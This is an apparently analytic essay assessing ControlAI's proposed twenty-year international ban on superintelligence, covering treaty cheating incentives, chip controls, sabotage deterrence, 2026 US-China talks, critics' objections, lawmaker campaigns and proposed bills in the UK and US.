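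| What a government expects from breaking the treaty | Imports advanced chips | Makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from more powerful AI | +2 | +6 |
| Loss of chips and trade | −5 | −1 |
| Loss of the treaty's other benefits | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −5 | +3 |

A state that imports its chips gains less from cheating, because a project cut off from new chips would soon fall behind. Self-sufficiency in chips therefore both raises the reward for cheating and lowers the penalty.

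ControlAI would want to add the risk of losing control. If leaders thought that cheating added ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and valued the catastrophe at −100, the self-sufficient state's total would fall from +3 to −7. But leaders would count only the risk their own project added. If they expected a rival to build superintelligence anyway, cheating might add less than three percentage points, and the total would stay positive. So ControlAI's argument that nobody gains is strongest when each side already trusts the inspections.

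China still seems to rely on imported advanced chips, but it is trying to change that. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because the country was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. A twenty-year ban would have to hold even if China caught up during that time. American export controls also already deny China the best chips, which leaves less to withhold as a threat.

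### What members would get

Access to chips could be offered as a reward for joining an agreement, as well as denied as a threat. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips that would build on existing export controls. The annotated draft treaty would likewise allow only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The United States would have to sell China more chips than it does now for China to find such an offer attractive.

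ControlAI's main offer to states that join is a share in GUARD's results. The podcast host asked why a country such as Nigeria would sign if its economy might grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti answered that Nigeria faces the same extinction risk as everyone else, and that members could use GUARD's AI for scientific problems and to automate some work. The host then asked whether GUARD would really share discoveries that people could misuse. Miotti agreed that even controllable AI for biology could help someone make new pathogens, so GUARD might give some results only to member governments. This restriction is sensible, but a government deciding whether to join cannot know what it will receive, or when.

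Stennett also objects that the plan deals with defection only in Phase 1, once the system of restrictions is in place, and wants inducements offered from the start. These would include access to markets and to chips with built-in controls, senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of tested models, and an early promise to share the profits of any safe and highly valuable AI. There would also be sanctions for leaving or staying out. Little in the plan's logic prevents ControlAI from making these offers earlier, so this criticism is easier to answer than the one about chips.

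The offers would also have to differ by country. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the United States has the least to gain, and Stennett expects it to see little reason to let China catch up. The United States may be harder to persuade today, though China may be harder to keep in an agreement once its chips are good enough.

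### Sabotage as an alternative

A state that does not trust treaties can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It argues that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would respond with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each side would expect this, so neither would make the attempt. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and continuing national competition in AI, so it does not aim at a ban.

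MAIM has one clear advantage over ControlAI's plan: it doesn't require a treaty. A state can threaten sabotage immediately, even against countries that would never sign one. But states must still detect a project before they can sabotage it, and the threat gives every developer a reason to hide and fortify its data centres. A treaty would also define violations in advance. Without one, each government must guess which training run its rival would treat as a bid for dominance, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. Deterrence also has to work every time for as long as anyone wants to build superintelligence, and a treaty with inspections could reduce how often it is needed.

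Some proposals combine international controls with deterrence. MIRI's treaty relies on inspections and sanctions, with force as a last resort. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would give an international body control over compute and give every participating nation the means to halt dangerous development anywhere. It urges governments to state early what would trigger a response, and suggests that countries without leading AI companies, such as France and the United Kingdom, could start the arrangement. Giving more countries the power to sabotage AI development would make it harder for one great power to cheat, but it would also allow more governments to act on a false alarm.

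### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The May talks in Beijing ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In September, after three days of meetings in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no breakthrough but valued the new working groups. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In this usage the term covers AI in general, so official statements about "super intelligence" do not show that the two countries are negotiating over systems that surpass humans.

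China's official written account of the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), records a pledge of more cooperation on AI and a plan to work towards "strategic stability". American officials made stronger claims when they spoke afterwards. Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

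Even if both governments honour everything their officials described, neither has accepted limits on training, a count of its chips or any inspections. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. This fits Stennett's suspicion that Washington may be the larger obstacle for now, although Xi's call for human control commits him to little. An incident channel would help any later treaty, because governments would need a quick way to ask about a suspicious project before acting against it. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

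## Whether a twenty-year ban is politically achievable

A legislature would first have to pass a ban. If the United States and China then agreed to prevent superintelligence, later leaders would have to keep the agreement for twenty years. That is five American presidential terms, probably including long stretches in which nothing visibly went wrong.

### How long a ban could last

Helm-Burger supports delaying advanced AI but would not count on more than "a handful of years". The most promising measure in *A path to human autonomy* is to nationalise the leading laboratories and put their researchers on a government project, but Helm-Burger expects even that to gain only two or three years. Meanwhile, the barriers to entry would fall, young scientists would build on the last generation's research, and trade secrets would leak. Helm-Burger would use the delay to develop obedient AI tools and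 eventually "digital people", conscious software minds that share human values and could keep pace with a rogue AI.

The estimate of two or three years assumes that research continues elsewhere. A treaty that also restricted chips worldwide should last longer, though Helm-Burger doubts that governments could hold back progress in software and hardware for decades.

On dw2, David Wood gives three reasons why a pause could last. Narrow AI could help inspectors, so monitoring might improve as fast as AI development does. People who understood the danger better would be less inclined to build superintelligence and more inclined to report anyone who tried. And once people saw how ordinary AI might provide clean energy, food and healthcare, they would support the pause out of hope as well as fear.

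Wood's argument about monitoring is the weakest, because better algorithms keep shrinking what inspectors have to find. The argument about hope matters more over twenty years. If the ban succeeded, there would be no disaster to remind voters why they had it, so they would need to get something from it to keep supporting it.

Wood sorts policies by how many organisations could legally work towards superintelligence:

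- many, with each one urged to be careful;
- one, a single global body;
- none, until it is clear how to make superintelligence safe, while other AI goes on improving;
- none, with a halt to major improvements in all other AI as well.

Wood would start by pausing superintelligence, because careful developers would lose a race to careless ones and even a single well-supervised body might lose control of what it built. The pause would not cover other AI at first. Halting all AI progress would be much harder to sell, since countries would have to give up the benefits that make an agreement attractive. A pause on superintelligence alone needs a list of specific restrictions, and Wood uses Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* as the example. Wood's agreement would also allow the pause to change, widening to all new AI if the science of intelligence went badly or letting a single body build superintelligence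 if it went well. The length of the pause would then depend on progress in that science, and the twenty-year figure would matter less.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Accelerationists and libertarians have mostly criticized proposals other than *A Narrow Path*, chiefly the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the proposal "misguided and potentially dangerous" and a futile attempt to stop technological progress.

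Other critics object to something broader or more extreme than A Narrow Path. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), quoted in Friedman (2025), *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, holds that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who would make AI research a crime and forbid anyone to own more than eight top-end chips without oversight. That criticism only partly applies to A Narrow Path, which would leave human researchers free to improve AI. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter on the AI educator Andrew Ng's site, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever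 messages will turn people against AI.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has made the most developed case against the 2025 statement. He debated the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on Liron Shapira's podcast. In the episode, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball argues that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems that people want. His example is an AI that has largely solved mathematics and speeds up several sciences, which he expects by about 2030 and thinks need not be dangerous. He says a ban could therefore "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities for the future".

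Ball also argues that nobody can establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do so, and the result might be "a global governmental cartel of some kind". This objection applies more to A Narrow Path than to the statement, which proposes no such body. GUARD, the plan's joint laboratory, would do research that is illegal for everyone else. Miotti could reply that GUARD would not be allowed to build superintelligence either, but it would still have a monopoly on the most advanced work short of that.

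Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence. A regulator would list unacceptable harms, and a company would have to show that its system was unlikely to cause them, as drug makers do. Ball replied that AI is too general for this. The regulator would need very broad powers, and industries threatened by AI would use them to block competition, for instance by demanding proof that a model would eliminate no jobs. Phase 0 mostly restricts particular capabilities and requires licences, which is closer to Tegmark's approach, so Ball's worry about lobbying applies to it more than the worry about definitions does.

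On the Future of Life Institute podcast, host Gus Docker raised the objection that such a ban would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that people already accept that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and few of them consider this totalitarian. He also answered the privacy objection by arguing that waiting would mean more surveillance later, whereas early limits could apply to a few large sites.

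The nuclear comparison is fair as long as inspectors need to visit only large data centres. It weakens if algorithms improve enough for dangerous systems to run on ordinary computers, because enforcing the ban would then require the surveillance that Miotti wants to avoid. The argument is a good reason to start early, but it does not show that the restrictions would stay light for twenty years.

### Doubts among people worried about AI risk

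Some people who take AI risk seriously think that demanding a long ban does harm. The philosopher William MacAskill made this objection in an online exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, not in response to ControlAI. MacAskill worried that readers would decide a decades-long international ban will never happen and that work on AI risk is therefore pointless, a reaction also seen with climate change. People might also neglect easier measures that each reduce the risk a little. MacAskill described talking to someone rich enough to double philanthropic funding for AI safety, who dismissed the field because they thought it meant stopping AI.

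A commenter replied that the easier measures would not bring the risk down to an acceptable level, so they should not count as wins. The disagreement depends largely on how likely each side thinks catastrophe is. MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover far below Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, which strengthens the case for partial measures. He also supports monitoring compute and having the option to slow down, and was unsure whether the book's message did harm overall.

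ControlAI's record is some evidence against the crowding-out worry. Its British campaign asked lawmakers for binding regulation, one of the easier measures, while the group kept arguing for a ban. The anecdote about the donor still matters, because a campaign can persuade many legislators and also put off people it never meets.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has accused ControlAI's leaders of being deceptive and of conflating extinction risk with other concerns about AI. Miotti responded by listing articles, testimony and broadcasts since 2023 that openly discuss extinction, and asked for sources for the accusations.

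### Shorter delays and other approaches

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do not act. Plan A's supervised slowdown would delay it by ten years, to 2040.

The project also considered a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team was sympathetic but expected such an agreement to become unstable. They thought people would need continued progress and a share of the gains to keep supporting it, and that a collapse could be very dangerous. This reasoning challenges *A Narrow Path*, although ControlAI would let ordinary AI improve and would share GUARD's results.

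Nate Soares holds nearly the opposite view. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future yet written, but doubted that it would work, because people working with AIs on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. He thought its best chance was to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. In the comments on the announcement, one contributor to Plan A proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms advance more slowly, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. ControlAI's twenty years is within that range, so its figure is not an outlier among people who have worked on the problem.

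The most common political objections to Plan A were that America would never agree and that China would never agree. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that it was hard to know where to start. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the plan was unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because an incomplete version would still help. A slowdown that lasts four years instead of ten still gives people time to prepare, which is an advantage over a ban, since a ban that fails after four years may end in a race.

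Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause and proposes much less than a twenty-year ban. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one, whereas ControlAI would forbid that kind of help altogether.

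Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected even to this plan, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge is easier to make against the head of a leading laboratory than against a campaign group that wants to stop the laboratories reaching their main goal. But Phase 0 relies on licences, which favour companies that can afford to comply with them. An administration whose advisers object to a three-month wait is unlikely to support a twenty-year ban.

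In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. Rather than a ban, they recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence. Governments could start on this without a treaty, and much of it would be useful even if superintelligence never came. But resilience would not be enough if ControlAI is right that superintelligence would overpower any institution.

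### What lawmakers and the public have backed

ControlAI responds to political pessimism by approaching politicians directly. *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes writing policies against superintelligence, then explaining them to every relevant person in the democratic process and asking each to take a public position. Countries would pass their own laws first and build pressure for a treaty. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026).

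In June, Miotti wrote that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers were warning about superintelligence and calling for "binding limits, up to a ban". That wording is accurate but easy to misread, because the two groups signed different texts. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK notes that experts have called extinction risk a global priority and warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks the government for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls for an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". One Canadian MP signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois members.

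Most of the 150 signed the weaker British text. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 British signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between its two houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, or 7%, had therefore signed.

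The campaign grew quickly, though. ControlAI started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three people working on it. Nearly half the politicians who were not already supporters when they met its staff went on to sign. The campaign gained supporters at about twice the yearly rate of Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. The study discloses a conflict of interest, since its authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

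The comparison with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign also shows how much more support ControlAI would need. Big Ask got 412 MPs, 64% of the House of Commons, to sign a motion for a climate law, and about 200,000 people wrote to their representatives. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. Climate change was already a familiar issue, and the campaign had a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI also faces stronger opposition. The study counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters over roughly the same period, compared with about one with ControlAI. In the United States, Miotti says, an industry-backed political fund was raising more than $125 million to spend against candidates who favour AI regulation.

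The public statements differ in the same way as the lawmakers' texts.

| Who signed | What they asked for | A ban? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 UK lawmakers (by May 2026) | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | No | No term |
| Canadian lawmakers | An international regime against superintelligence | Yes | No end date |
| Almost 65,000 people (October 2025) | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Yes | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
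| More than 1,100 AI company employees (July 2026) | US support for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | No | No term |

The October 2025 statement is the strongest evidence of support for a ban, and its signatories cross the usual political lines. According to the Future of Life Institute, they include eight Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. But none of them asked for a twenty-year ban, and people who want different things can sign the same statement. Daniel Kokotajlo signed because it seemed like common sense, but noted that it was not a detailed policy. He later co-wrote Plan A, which aims to build superintelligence by 2040.

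The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that many people inside the industry want the option of slowing down. Tools to slow automated research would help enforce a ban, but the signatories did not ask for one.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reports a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of respondents agreed with the statement's demand and 5% preferred the status quo. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. If that figure comes from the same poll, it seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people who were unsure. The demand mentions no costs, so the 64% is weak evidence that voters would accept a long treaty with China or give up a medical advance.

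### From statements to law

Legislators have now proposed bans in both countries. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would make developing superintelligence in the UK a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and the government has declined to back this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers are instead exploring narrower measures against national-security risks.

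Even some supporters of ControlAI's campaign want something other than a ban. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who signed the statement, told Fortune (2026) that success would include major investment in the UK's own AI capabilities, along with formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act five days before Sobel's bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would go further than A Narrow Path by permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce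 Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

The bill's definition also partly supports Ball's objection. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A court could plausibly apply that to the best models already on sale. Out-Law described the bill as unlikely to get far against the Trump administration and a Republican Congress.

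Narrower measures have drawn support from more than one party. Eleven MPs from three parties backed an amendment by Sobel that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan American bill that ControlAI supports, would require a way to deactivate dangerous systems, according to the office of Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began.

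Governments can also act quickly without new legislation when a danger is concrete. In his June essay, Miotti describes how the Trump administration responded to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model with an executive order on voluntary safety reviews. The administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and a scaled-back version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both. By November, Anthropic had made a newer version of Fable generally available.
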